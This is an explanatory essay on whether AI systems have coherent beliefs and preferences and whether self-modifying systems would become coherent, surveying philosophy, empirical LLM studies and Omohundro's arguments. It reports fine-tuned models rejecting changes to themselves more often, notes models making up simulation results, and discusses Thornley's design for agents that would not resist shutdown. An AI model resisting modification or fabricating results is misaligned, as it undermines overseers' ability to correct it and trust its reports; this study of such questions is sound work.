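Philosophers also dispute whether coherence matters for its own sake. Niko Kolodny doubts that anyone has a reason to be coherent as such. Suppose an assistant believes both that it will rain and that it will stay dry, and the forecast clearly points to rain. The forecast already gives the assistant a good reason to drop the second belief. Dropping it removes the contradiction, so the assistant seems to need no separate reason to avoid contradictions. On this view, incoherence is only a sign that the assistant has ignored some other reason.

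Worsnip defends coherence as a separate part of rationality. Someone who misjudges what her evidence supports, but whose beliefs all fit together, makes a different mistake from someone who believes a contradiction. Coherence also doesn't settle which of two contradictory beliefs to give up, because dropping either one is enough. In his 2021 book, Worsnip argues that coherence guides deliberation, because we have reason to rule out incoherent combinations before we choose among the others.

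Ties are a difficult case for Kolodny. If the garden and the hall are equally good, the assistant has sufficient reason to plan for either, but it would be a mistake to plan to hold the whole party in both at once. A defender of Kolodny can answer that booking both means paying two deposits, which is an ordinary reason not to do it. Ordinary reasons may be enough for an AI system that other people use, because the family cannot plan around an assistant whose advice depends on their choice of words, whether or not coherence has any value of its own.

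An agent can also have ordinary reasons to accept some incoherence. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* argues that agents with limited resources have to choose between ways of thinking that promote coherence and ways that promote accuracy. For example, an assistant that made every forecast with one crude rule could easily keep its answers consistent. If it used a separate method for each kind of question, it might be more accurate, but its answers would sometimes be inconsistent.

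Some AI systems may also not be subject to any demand for coherence. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out that a toaster is not irrational, because standards of rationality do not apply to it. They argue that a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. The internal states of a model that has only learned to predict text are not beliefs in this sense, because they succeed whenever they help predict the text, even if they are false. Further training that rewards truthful answers can change this, so they conclude that coherence norms apply to some language models but not others.

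### How the notions come apart

A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. Each row of this table describes a possible assistant.

| Case | What fits together | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic coherence without stable values | It always gives 0.6 to rain and 0.4 to dry weather. | It puts cost first when it plans a birthday and comfort first when it plans a wedding, for no reason it could defend. |
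| Stable values with exploitable credences | It always puts the guests' comfort first. | It gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to dry weather, so a bettor can take 0.20 from it with two tickets. |
| Stable answers that contradict one another | It gives the same answers however the family words the questions. | It answers that the hall is bigger than the barn, the barn bigger than the school, and the school bigger than the hall. |
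| Coherence at each moment with change over time | Its credences and preferences satisfy all the axioms on Monday and again on Tuesday. | On Monday it prefers the party that most guests can attend. On Tuesday it prefers the cheapest, although it has learned nothing new. |

Stable values matter most directly for self-modification. Most of the axioms concern one agent at one time, but self-modification involves both a system and its successor, which acts later and often in new situations. Suppose the assistant in the last row changed because it edited its own prompt on Monday night. Both versions would pass every test of preference coherence, but the family could no longer use their experience with the first to predict how the second would behave.

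Formal coherence also matters, because inconsistent credences can determine whether the party assistant approves a line such as "always recommend the hall". But correcting those credences would not ensure that the successor kept the same values.

Values should not be completely fixed either. The assistant that added an exception for serious danger improved its principles, and the family may want to correct others later. To check whether a successor still respects the limits people have set, the family has to give the assistant and its successor the same choices and compare the results, because a coherence score for the successor alone would not show that its values had changed.

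## How coherent are present AI systems?

A language model's probabilities for related questions are usually consistent when it answers them in one conversation, but often inconsistent when it answers them in separate conversations. Its preferences look orderly in simple tests but much less so in stricter ones. Studies disagree about whether larger models are more coherent.

### Forecasts from separate sessions

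For their study of stock forecasts, Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers about 100 randomly chosen pairs of a stock and a date in late 2025. Each question gave the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, in units of their standard deviation. Cut-offs at −1, 0 and 1 divide the next day's possible returns into four ranges, which combine into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. They asked each question in a new session, as if it came from a different user.

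The bettor's guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A profit of 0.199 means that at least one of the 14 probabilities would have to change by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent. Even GPT-OSS-120B's errors were too large to come from rounding, which could produce a profit of at most 0.00005. On six of the 100 stock-days, the guaranteed profit for GPT-OSS-120B was 0.01 or more.

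The models differed far less in accuracy than in coherence. Their average squared errors all lay between 0.197 and 0.216, and only 32 of the 105 pairs of models differed clearly, compared with 101 pairs for coherence. The correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings therefore relies on an uncertain accuracy ranking. Some models also had training data from after the forecast dates, which could have improved their accuracy.

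Questions with more logical links produced more incoherence. Adding questions can never lower the incoherence score, so Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the questions were linked. In a linked set, four of the probabilities had to add up to a fifth. For example, the probabilities that stock A falls sharply while stock B lands in each of its four ranges must add up to the probability that stock A falls sharply. Linked sets scored about 0.001 higher when the questions connected two stocks and 0.002 higher when they connected two days. The 0.002 increase is as large as GPT-OSS-120B's score on the basic questions.

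Irrelevant remarks could raise the score about tenfold. The most harmful were that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%" and that the user felt optimistic. Mentioning a morning coffee or a phone battery at 70% also made the forecasts less coherent. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1 even if the user's optimism were evidence about a stock.

Relevant information did not reliably help either. A table of how often past returns had fallen in each range lowered the score, but instructions to count those frequencies and then apply judgment raised it, as did a news headline about the company.

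Little of this incoherence is due to chance. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs to 95% of the questions, so it mostly repeated the same conflicting numbers. But when Andrews and Sarkar asked it all 14 questions at once, its incoherence almost disappeared. They tested these variations in wording only on this model.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found a similar contrast with questions about politics, technology and entertainment. They tested three rules: the probabilities of the alternatives must add up to 1, a broader event cannot be less likely than a narrower one, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. When they asked each question in a separate chat, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the cases. When they asked the questions in the same chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 3 of the 30 cases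 and Gemma 4 31B in one.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that models have learned the elementary rules but have no lasting beliefs to apply them to across chats. When its earlier answers are in the chat, a model may simply adjust the next one to match. If the party assistant has given a 60% chance of rain, it can get 40% for dry weather by subtraction, whether or not 60% was a good estimate. Its answers are then coherent within that chat, but a family member who opens a new one may get a different forecast.

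### Updating on evidence

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models update their probabilities correctly as evidence arrives. One test used the game Twenty Questions, in which a model tries to identify an animal from yes-or-no answers. Because there is no official probability that an animal "lives in the sea", they compared each model with its own judgments.

Suppose a model considers a dolphin and an otter equally likely at first. It gives a 0.9 chance that the answer to "Does it live in the sea?" would be yes for the dolphin, and 0.3 for the otter. For "Does it use tools?", it gives 0.4 and 0.8. If both answers turn out to be yes, and each depends only on the animal, the model should multiply its judgments:

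dolphin: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36; otter: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

Its credences should then be 0.36/0.60 = 0.6 for the dolphin and 0.4 for the otter. A model that now favours the otter is inconsistent with its earlier credences, whichever answer is correct.

The other test, ProteinWorld, used invented proteins and experiments. Each model had to identify which of eight kinds a protein was from up to six experiments. The researchers gave the model every probability it needed, so they could compare its answer with the correct one.

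Without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering), all five models did badly at both tasks. By the end, they gave the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner that chose its own questions did. With reasoning switched on, the three models that could reason calculated almost exactly the right probabilities in the simpler version of ProteinWorld, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent with its own judgments for up to ten questions about animals.

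A harder version of ProteinWorld had no exact formula and required a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized this, but it performed much worse than the ideal reasoner when it couldn't run code. Models that couldn't run code often made up simulation results. When Gemini could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal reasoner.

These results show that some models can follow the standard rule for updating when they have enough room to calculate. Success in ProteinWorld is mainly evidence of mathematical skill, because the model receives all the probabilities in advance, which a family asking about rain would rarely supply. Twenty Questions is closer to ordinary use, and even the best model stayed consistent for only about half the game.

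### Preferences on a ladder

In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that language models have coherent preferences, and that coherence is greater in larger and more capable models. They asked models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 510, on subjects ranging from personal finances to global politics. They then tried to assign each outcome a utility so that the utilities would reproduce the choices. According to Ajayi and colleagues, Mazeika's team also checked whether the preferences were transitive and fitted expected utility theory, and whether the models traded one good for another at consistent rates.

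All three checks used a fixed list of outcomes. Ajayi and colleagues created new cases by taking an outcome from the earlier study and writing three worse versions and three better ones to make a seven-step ladder. A ladder might run from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. They kept 100 ladders after another AI model checked that the steps were in a sensible order.

The researchers then compared every step with 30 unrelated outcomes, asking each question 20 times, half of them with the options swapped. For each ladder and unrelated outcome, this gave seven win rates, or 3,000 sets of seven for each model. If a model prefers better versions, the win rate should never fall from one step to the next. This table gives the share of sets that passed:

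| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 72% | 74% |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 80% | 71% |

GPT-5.4 without reasoning picked the better of two steps on the same ladder 99% of the time, so the failures don't come from confusion about which step is better. Yet in most of its comparisons between a ladder option and an unrelated outcome, at least one improvement to the ladder option made the model less likely to choose it.

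The test is strict, since seven different win rates in random order would rise at every step only once in 5,040 tries. Even a 25% pass rate is therefore far above chance. One changed answer out of 20 is enough to fail a set. A fall from 0.90 to 0.80 counts as a failure, even though the model still prefers both steps to the unrelated outcome and its preferences form no cycle. Ajayi and colleagues reply that most win rates were close to 0 or 1, so many of the falls were probably real reversals.

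The test is too lenient in that a model can pass without responding to the improvements at all. If it always rejects the ladder option, its win rates are all 0 and it passes. This matters for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score but unusually flat win rates. Only 58% of its sets showed a statistically clear upward trend with reasoning on, compared with 77% on average across models. Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders, which may have given it an advantage.

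The scores varied by subject. With reasoning, the average was 89% for outcomes about life and species but 39% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in the texts they learned from. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because those two subjects had only four and three ladders, respectively.

### Do models rank moral values?

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for a more basic kind of order. They asked five models which of two described violations was worse, where each violated a different one of seven moral principles, such as physical care, loyalty, fairness and sanctity. The seven principles form 21 pairs. Each model judged every pair at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model and 60 sets in total.

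A model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Wasson and colleagues measured the strength of each preference from the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the first token of the answer, so they did not have to ask the question repeatedly. Because they used the first token, the models could not reason before answering.

In 36 of the 60 sets, one ranking of the principles matched the model's preferred option in every pair. If the models had chosen at random, about one set in 416 would have fitted a ranking, so their choices had considerable structure. But only 8 sets fitted a ranking when the model had to favour the higher-ranked violation with a probability of at least 0.9. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a ranking and 6 passing the stricter test.

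A model might also switch between several reasonable rankings, as a person torn between loyalty and fairness might. Wasson and colleagues tested this and found that only 13 of the 60 sets could have come from a mixture of rankings.

Swapping the order of the two options throughout changed either the ranking or the places where no ranking fitted in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, Grok, a model from xAI, went from ranking physical care as the worst violation to ranking it as the second least serious. Different rankings at different levels of severity could be reasonable, because the situations differ. A change that depends on which situation comes first is much harder to justify, although people's moral judgments also show such effects.

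When the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models seemed to have a clear moral ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. These rankings matched none of the individual sets. An invented example with three violations shows how this can happen. Each number is the probability that the model calls the first violation worse:

| Comparison | One set | Another set | Average |
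|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm or sacrilege | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Sacrilege or disloyalty | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Physical harm or disloyalty | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

The preferences in each set form a cycle, and the two cycles run in opposite directions. But the averages have no cycle, ranking physical harm first, sacrilege second and disloyalty third. The win rates in the ladder study are also averages over the two orders of presentation, so they can hide this kind of instability.

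Models choose more coherently when the options are easy to compare. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described only by their expected return and risk. The choices were transitive or nearly so, and every model preferred less risk for the same return. But moving an investment within the list could change how much a model valued it, and adding a third investment that was worse in every respect could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. These effects changed the model's choice only when the options were nearly tied.

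AI systems are more coherent when ranking the investments than when making moral choices, probably because two numbers are enough to rank them, and almost any fixed trade-off between those numbers gives a transitive order. No such formula exists for comparing a damaged temple with a betrayed friend, so irrelevant features of the question probably have more influence.

### Errors that vary from run to run

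Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "incoherence" for something else. They ask a model the same question many times and divide its error into two parts. Bias is the error of its average answer, and variance measures how much the answers scatter around that average:

error = bias² + variance.

Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.9 in half of its runs and 0.5 in the other half, and it rains. The average is 0.7, so the squared bias is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Each answer is 0.2 from the average, so the variance is 0.2² = 0.04. The total error is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13, and the error-incoherence is 0.04/0.13, or about 31%. If the model had answered 0.7 every time, the error-incoherence would have been 0%.

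This measure has little to do with the probability axioms. A model that keeps repeating the same conflicting numbers, as GPT-OSS-120B mostly did with the stock forecasts, has an error-incoherence close to zero.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. On all of them, when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of their error.

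Harder questions also take more reasoning, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had a higher share of variance but were about as accurate. Reasoning itself may not cause the increase, because when the researchers instructed models to reason for longer, the share fell slightly for all except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers to a question reduced the share much more.

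*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for why longer attempts produce more varied answers. A short argument may support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long argument can make almost any of them seem plausible. The questions would then cause the variation even if nothing were wrong with the models. Comparing long and short attempts cannot rule this out.

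The results on model size were mixed. Among the Qwen3 models, variance made up a smaller share of the larger models' error on easy questions. On the hardest questions, that share stayed the same or rose unsteadily with size. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the error.

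The blogger RobertM objects in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* that a broken model counts as perfectly coherent if it always gives the same wrong answer. He adds that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. A commenter notes that variation isn't always a defect, since the best strategy in some games is to vary one's moves at random.

One of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency". Another maintained that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors less variable, and that the effect of longer tasks is very reliable. The measure can show whether a model's mistakes are predictable, but not whether its beliefs or preferences fit together.

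### Must a next-word predictor be incoherent?

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that incoherence is inherent in language models. His argument concerns the difference between estimating a probability and predicting which estimate comes next in a text.

Suppose a model is unsure which of three forecasts is right. Its text probabilities are 0.4 for the first and 0.3 for each of the others:

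| | Probability that the model gives this forecast | Rain starts in the morning | Rain starts in the afternoon | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Forecast 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Forecast 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each forecast is coherent, but the model's answers can still be incoherent when taken together. If the model always writes the likeliest answer, it gives 30% for the morning and 40% for the afternoon, because it follows the first forecast. But it gives 30% for "morning or afternoon", because two forecasts with a combined probability of 0.6 both give that number. A bettor can sell it tickets on the morning and the afternoon for 0.30 and 0.40, buy a ticket on "morning or afternoon" from it for 0.30, and keep 0.40 whatever happens. Sampling answers in proportion to their probabilities is worse, because the model can then give different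 answers to the same question.

A person with the same uncertainty would average the forecasts. That gives 21% for the morning, 25% for the afternoon and 46% for either, which is coherent.

Goldstein constructs a similar case for preferences. If a model gives the ranking ABC a probability of 0.4 and the rankings BCA, CAB and CBA a probability of 0.2 each, it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with a probability of 0.6. This makes it vulnerable to a money pump.

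The argument assumes that the model's text probabilities reflect a consistent interpretation of the sentences, and that the model spreads its probability over several answers. The second assumption is needed because a next-word predictor that was nearly certain to write 21%, 25% and 46% would be coherent. Goldstein accepts that such a model is conceivable but thinks training works against it, because the training texts contain many different answers and training discourages extreme predictions.

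That may fairly describe a model that only imitates text, but companies also train their models to give correct answers, and a model that predicts the next word can still learn from this training to make one answer almost certain. A reasoning model can also work out the average before it writes its answer. The near-exact probabilities in ProteinWorld and the transitive choices between investments suggest that models can often avoid the problem in practice.

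The argument also does not explain the incoherence in the stock forecasts. It implies that conflicts arise when a model's answers to the same question vary, but GPT-OSS-120B usually repeated the same answer. Its forecasts conflicted because it handled related questions differently, which violates Goldstein's first assumption.

Goldstein's view of conversations has more support, because it matches the results of both forecasting studies. He accepts that a model can be coherent within one conversation, where it has access to its earlier answers, but expects more incoherence when each question starts a new conversation. His title is also literally true, since no computer can meet the demand for logical omniscience. But that applies to every AI system and does not mean a language model must fail on questions as simple as the chance of rain.

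### Does coherence increase with scale?

Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence rises with scale, but Ajayi and colleagues did not find this. GPT-5.4 Mini did better on the ladders than the full-sized GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, passed 60% of the time without reasoning, slightly more often than GPT-5.4 did with reasoning. In the stock forecasts, GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

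The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A larger model could become better at ranking a fixed list of outcomes without becoming better at extending that ranking to new versions of those outcomes, so the studies of preferences do not directly contradict each other.

Error-incoherence can rise even when a model's bias and variance both fall. In the rain example, the squared bias was 0.09 and the variance 0.04. If a larger model reduced these to 0.01 and 0.02, its total error would fall from 0.13 to 0.03, but the share from variance would rise from 31% to 67%.

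The effect of size is also hard to separate from the effect of training. Companies often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, a practice called distillation. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation may make the small models' values more coherent, which would explain Mini's results, but they did not test this. Reasoning also raised the score of GPT-5.4 Nano by 33 percentage points, enough to overtake the full-sized model run without reasoning. When models use different amounts of reasoning, it can be easy to mistake the effect of reasoning for an effect of size. The stock forecasts have this problem because each model used its provider's default reasoning setting.

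The Qwen3 models offer a cleaner comparison because they share a basic design and all of them reason. The effect of size on their coherence depended on how hard the questions were. A study that used mostly easy questions would find that larger models are more coherent, while one with mostly hard questions might find no improvement.

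## Would an incoherent system make itself coherent?

A system that can change itself could remove its own inconsistencies. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, argues that self-improving systems will do this and converge on the expected-utility maximizer described in economics textbooks.

Omohundro bases his case for the axioms on the waste that violations cause, rather than on how reasonable the axioms seem. He treats each violation as a "vulnerability", something that uses up time, space, matter or energy without advancing the system's goals. An agent with circular preferences among cities, for example, burns fuel driving round and round. A system that examines itself would have a reason to remove such faults, whatever its original design, and Omohundro claims that a system with none left must maximize expected utility.

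That last step requires that breaking any of the axioms exposes an agent to a sure loss. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, points out that nobody has shown this for continuity. An agent that breaks continuity might pay a cent to avoid even the smallest chance of a catastrophe. That may be a poor bargain, but it isn't a sure loss, because the agent avoids a risk in return.

Omohundro expects self-improvement to remove weaknesses more thoroughly than evolution does. His *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* describes a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and attacked it every day for a month. Evolution would remove this habit only if birds often met such bumpers, whereas a self-improving system could look for weaknesses that have not yet harmed it. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) adds the condition that removing them must not take too many resources.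 He thinks circular preferences take few resources to remove, and *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) predicts that systems will represent their goals as utility functions, which rule out such preferences.

Arbital reaches a similar conclusion without assuming so much foresight. The taxi passenger who keeps returning to Berkeley can notice the missing $150 without a theory of rationality. Even an agent with jumbled, shifting drives might notice such a loss and modify itself, and if it doesn't, its programmers might modify it. Arbital allows for exceptions, such as a training process that produces a capable agent but never corrects one kind of incoherence, provided the agent also tolerates that incoherence when it examines itself.

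### Where the pressure comes from

Grace identifies three routes to coherence: an agent may reform itself, the people or training processes that produce it may reform it, or more coherent rivals may outcompete it.

In her example, an assistant signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week. It then accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, followed by a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original membership offered. If the assistant actually wants to save money and get a good membership, but weighs these aims differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could invent a utility function that favours this sequence. Its makers also have a reason to change it if they want to save the user money. A rival assistant that stopped at the $5 membership could also win customers from it.

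AI Impacts lists conditions that must hold, roughly, before an agent will reform itself:

- It can detect the inconsistency.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
- The possibility of loss motivates it to become coherent.
- It can alter its own preferences.

An agent's makers will likewise correct incoherence only if they notice it, care about it and can change the agent. However, they may be correcting a difference in values rather than incoherence. Suppose an assistant consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays and pays $15 for one, although its user would refuse to pay $13. The assistant is coherent, but the user still has a reason to change it. Rivals exert pressure only where incoherence harms the agent because, as Omohundro notes, they cannot punish a weakness they are not exploiting.

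Present language models often fail the first of AI Impacts' conditions. If a model gives conflicting answers to related questions in separate conversations, it cannot compare them, although its developers can. Incoherence may also be unlikely to cause a loss. Bales points out that an adversary must know a system's circular preferences and control the goods in question to exploit them. Fraud or threats may be easier, and coherence does not protect against those.

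A model that could alter its preferences might still decline to. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on descriptions of themselves changed what they said about being modified. Some fine-tuned versions rejected changes to themselves more often than the original models did. The choices were hypothetical and no model had access to its own weights, but the result suggests that a model's willingness to change itself depends partly on training.

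AI Impacts concludes that incoherent systems face some pressure to become coherent, but that it may often be too weak to matter. Grace notes that people still give inconsistent answers to Allais's puzzle after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. She adds that this is weak evidence about AI, because computers have quickly learned to do other things that took humans just as long.

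### Why would an incoherent agent want to change?

An agent whose values conflict may not want to stop losing money, because it can use those values to justify any loss. Suppose an assistant considers an extra hour in the village hall worth exactly $10 in one comparison and exactly $20 in another. By its own valuations, $10 and $20 are then worth the same, so going from $20 to $10 leaves it no worse off. AI Impacts similarly argues that an agent that loses money through a series of exchanges could decide that losing money is good, because it approved of every step, rather than decide that the exchanges were a mistake.

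The assistant could therefore justify raising its higher valuation to $30 as easily as lowering it to $10. Similarly, in standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Grace is not sure that an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform, but she guesses that such creatures often do. People who discover they have valued something inconsistently do not usually decide that everything is worth the same.

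The taxi example avoids this problem only by taking the passenger's desire for money as fixed. If she took her taste in cities as fixed instead, she could decide that she had been wrong to mind losing $150. So an agent needs to trust some of its values or rules more than others before it can use a loss to decide what to change. *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* makes the related criticism that Omohundro's argument assumes a system that is already rational enough. Some systems, such as those that only learn from labelled examples, may never reach that level.

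### Three ways to break a cycle

An agent that wants to be coherent still has to decide which preferences to give up. Suppose an assistant prefers the garden to the hall, the hall to the barn, and the barn to the garden. Reversing any one of these preferences produces a consistent order:

| Preference it gives up | New order, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Garden over hall | Hall, barn, garden |
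| Hall over barn | Barn, garden, hall |
| Barn over garden | Garden, hall, barn |

Each repair ranks a different venue first, but all of them keep two of the three original preferences, so counting how many preferences survive gives no reason to choose one repair over another.

The final ranking can therefore depend on arbitrary details, such as where the assistant starts and which switch it blames. Suppose it has booked the garden and pays $5 for each switch. It moves the party to the barn, then to the hall, then back to the garden, and notices that it has spent $15. If it blames the last switch, it stops preferring the garden to the hall, and the garden drops to last place. If it blames the first switch, it stops preferring the barn to the garden, and the garden comes first. If it had started in the hall and blamed the last switch, the barn would have come first.

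Knowing how strong each preference is can help. Suppose the assistant would pay $60 to have the garden instead of the hall, $50 to have the hall instead of the barn, and $10 to have the barn instead of the garden. With consistent values, the three differences would add up to zero, because they lead back to the starting point. Here they add up to 120. Subtracting 40 from each is the correction with the smallest total squared change, and gives

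60 − 40 = 20, 50 − 40 = 10, 10 − 40 = −30.

The assistant now values the garden $20 more than the hall and $30 more than the barn, so it has reversed its weakest preference. But if all three preferences had been worth $50, the same rule would have reduced each to zero and left the assistant indifferent among the venues. The original preferences don't require this rule, so using it is an additional choice.

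Bales adds that repairing a cycle has a downside by the agent's present standards. If the assistant gives up its preference for the barn over the garden, its successor will pay to move a party from the barn to the garden. By the original assistant's preferences, that is paying to make things worse. Bales assumes that the agent cares about the outcome itself, whoever brings it about. The assistant could also limit its losses without changing its preferences, for example by allowing itself only one switch per party. Noticing a loss is therefore not always enough to make an agent coherent.

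Grace expects reformed agents to resemble their former selves but with less internal conflict. For example, an agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about twelve. This is plausible when the agent can compromise between two numbers. But a family can hold its party in only one place, and if the assistant repairs the cycle in its preferences, the venue it used to prefer to the hall could become its last choice.

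Omohundro warns that if people do not choose a system's utility function, the system will choose one for itself. In the cycle example, this matters even if he is right that systems converge on coherence, because an observer could predict that the assistant will become coherent without knowing which venue it will prefer.

### Would a system fill the gaps in its preferences?

Some incoherent agents have gaps in their preferences instead of cycles. Omohundro thinks a rational system must be able to compare all outcomes because it may have to choose between any two of them, but an agent can choose an outcome without preferring it. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water but can still pick one arbitrarily. Once the mule starts walking, an observer can predict where it will end up, though it could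 just as well have gone the other way.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that many such gaps are unstable, because a single agent could gain by modifying itself just as the two friends gained from the pizza contract. They argue that this incentive disappears only when a utility function can describe the agent. They acknowledge that the friends might fail to reach a contract if they disagree about which offers are likely or how to share the gains.

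Thornley replied that an agent that foresees the offers can plan for them, and one that doesn't foresee them will never notice what it missed. If he is right, the pressure to fill the gaps comes from designers or training, whereas Omohundro expects the agent to reform itself.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports Thornley with a formal rule. At each step, the agent may pick any plan that is still acceptable, unless that plan was clearly worse at an earlier step than another plan that is still acceptable. The rule never requires the agent to choose against its preferences. Under the paper's stated conditions, an agent that follows the rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen.

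An agent with gaps in its preferences might gradually begin to behave as if it had none. If it knows the possible sequences of choices, its later behaviour only carries out a plan that it picked arbitrarily, as the mule did. Critics object that this just means the agent completes its preferences earlier, when it picks the plan. If the agent does not know what choices lie ahead, proofs for the simplest cases, where chance plays no part, show that gaps can close only when new options appear. Even then, there will always be sets of options that the agent cannot rank.

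This matters for safety because some designers want to keep the gaps in an agent's preferences. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between possible futures in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent might prefer earning more money by Friday to earning less by Friday, but have no preference between running until Friday and running until Saturday. Thornley proves that, under further conditions, the agent will maximize expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for each length of time. It would then have no reason to spend resources on preventing a shutdown, but it could gain one if it later filled in the missing preferences.

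### Does greater intelligence bring greater coherence?

Omohundro's prediction would be more convincing if minds generally became more coherent as they became more intelligent. Studies of present models disagree about whether larger ones are more coherent, and evidence from animals may even suggest that coherence falls as intelligence rises. Bales cites research suggesting that many animals come close to satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory, while humans violate them in various ways. One possible explanation is that a more intelligent agent notices more differences between situations and forms preferences about them. It then has more preferences to keep consistent, and its mistakes are harder to find.

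Successful organizations can also have circular preferences. Bales imagines a company board that decides by majority vote. Its members rank three plans as follows:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A three-member board that decides by majority vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one, even if each member's preferences are consistent. Companies face strong competition, yet many still use majority votes. Either the cycles rarely do them much harm, or voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. An AI system could similarly tolerate some incoherence and work on more useful improvements, such as learning more about the stock market.

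A common reply is that difficult tasks require coherence, because an agent that kept changing its mind about what it was building could not complete a project lasting several weeks. This is a good reason to expect coherence within a project but not across projects, since the same model could pursue conflicting aims in two separate projects and complete both.

Bales doubts that systems will necessarily modify themselves to avoid exploitation, but he expects development to push them towards expected utility maximization. He thinks they may come closest to it in situations they meet often or in which someone is likely to exploit them. A system could then be coherent in its everyday work but much less so in decisions about its own design, if it had rarely faced such decisions.

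## What can go wrong when an incoherent system modifies itself?

An incoherent system may modify itself without first repairing its inconsistencies, or it may repair them arbitrarily, as with the circular preferences among the garden, the hall and the barn. Different kinds of incoherence can also lead to a bad successor in several other ways.

### Preferences that change with time

A system can satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory today and again tomorrow, yet reject tomorrow the plan it made today. One cause is discounting, which means valuing a reward less the later it arrives. Suppose an agent values x dollars that will arrive in D days at

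x / (1 + D).

It can have either $100 on day 10 or $110 on day 11. Its preference depends on when someone asks:

| Day of the question | Value of $100 on day 10 | Value of $110 on day 11 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100/11 = 9.09 | 110/12 = 9.17 | $110 |
| 1 | 100/10 = 10.00 | 110/11 = 10.00 | Neither |
| 2 | 100/9 = 11.11 | 110/10 = 11.00 | $100 |
| 10 | 100/1 = 100 | 110/2 = 55 | $100 |

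*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes the same reversal in people. Many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

A trader can exploit this agent even though its preferences on any single day are consistent. If the agent is due to receive $100 on day 10, it will pay a cent on day 0 to exchange that for $110 on day 11, and another cent on day 2 to reverse the exchange. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* argues that because money pumps unfold over time, an agent that wants to avoid exploitation needs preferences that are consistent across time as well as at each moment.

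Suppose the agent can now edit itself. On day 0 it can foresee that it will change its mind, and it has a reason to prevent this. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, describe an edit that would work. The successor values a payment at

x / (1 + D + m),

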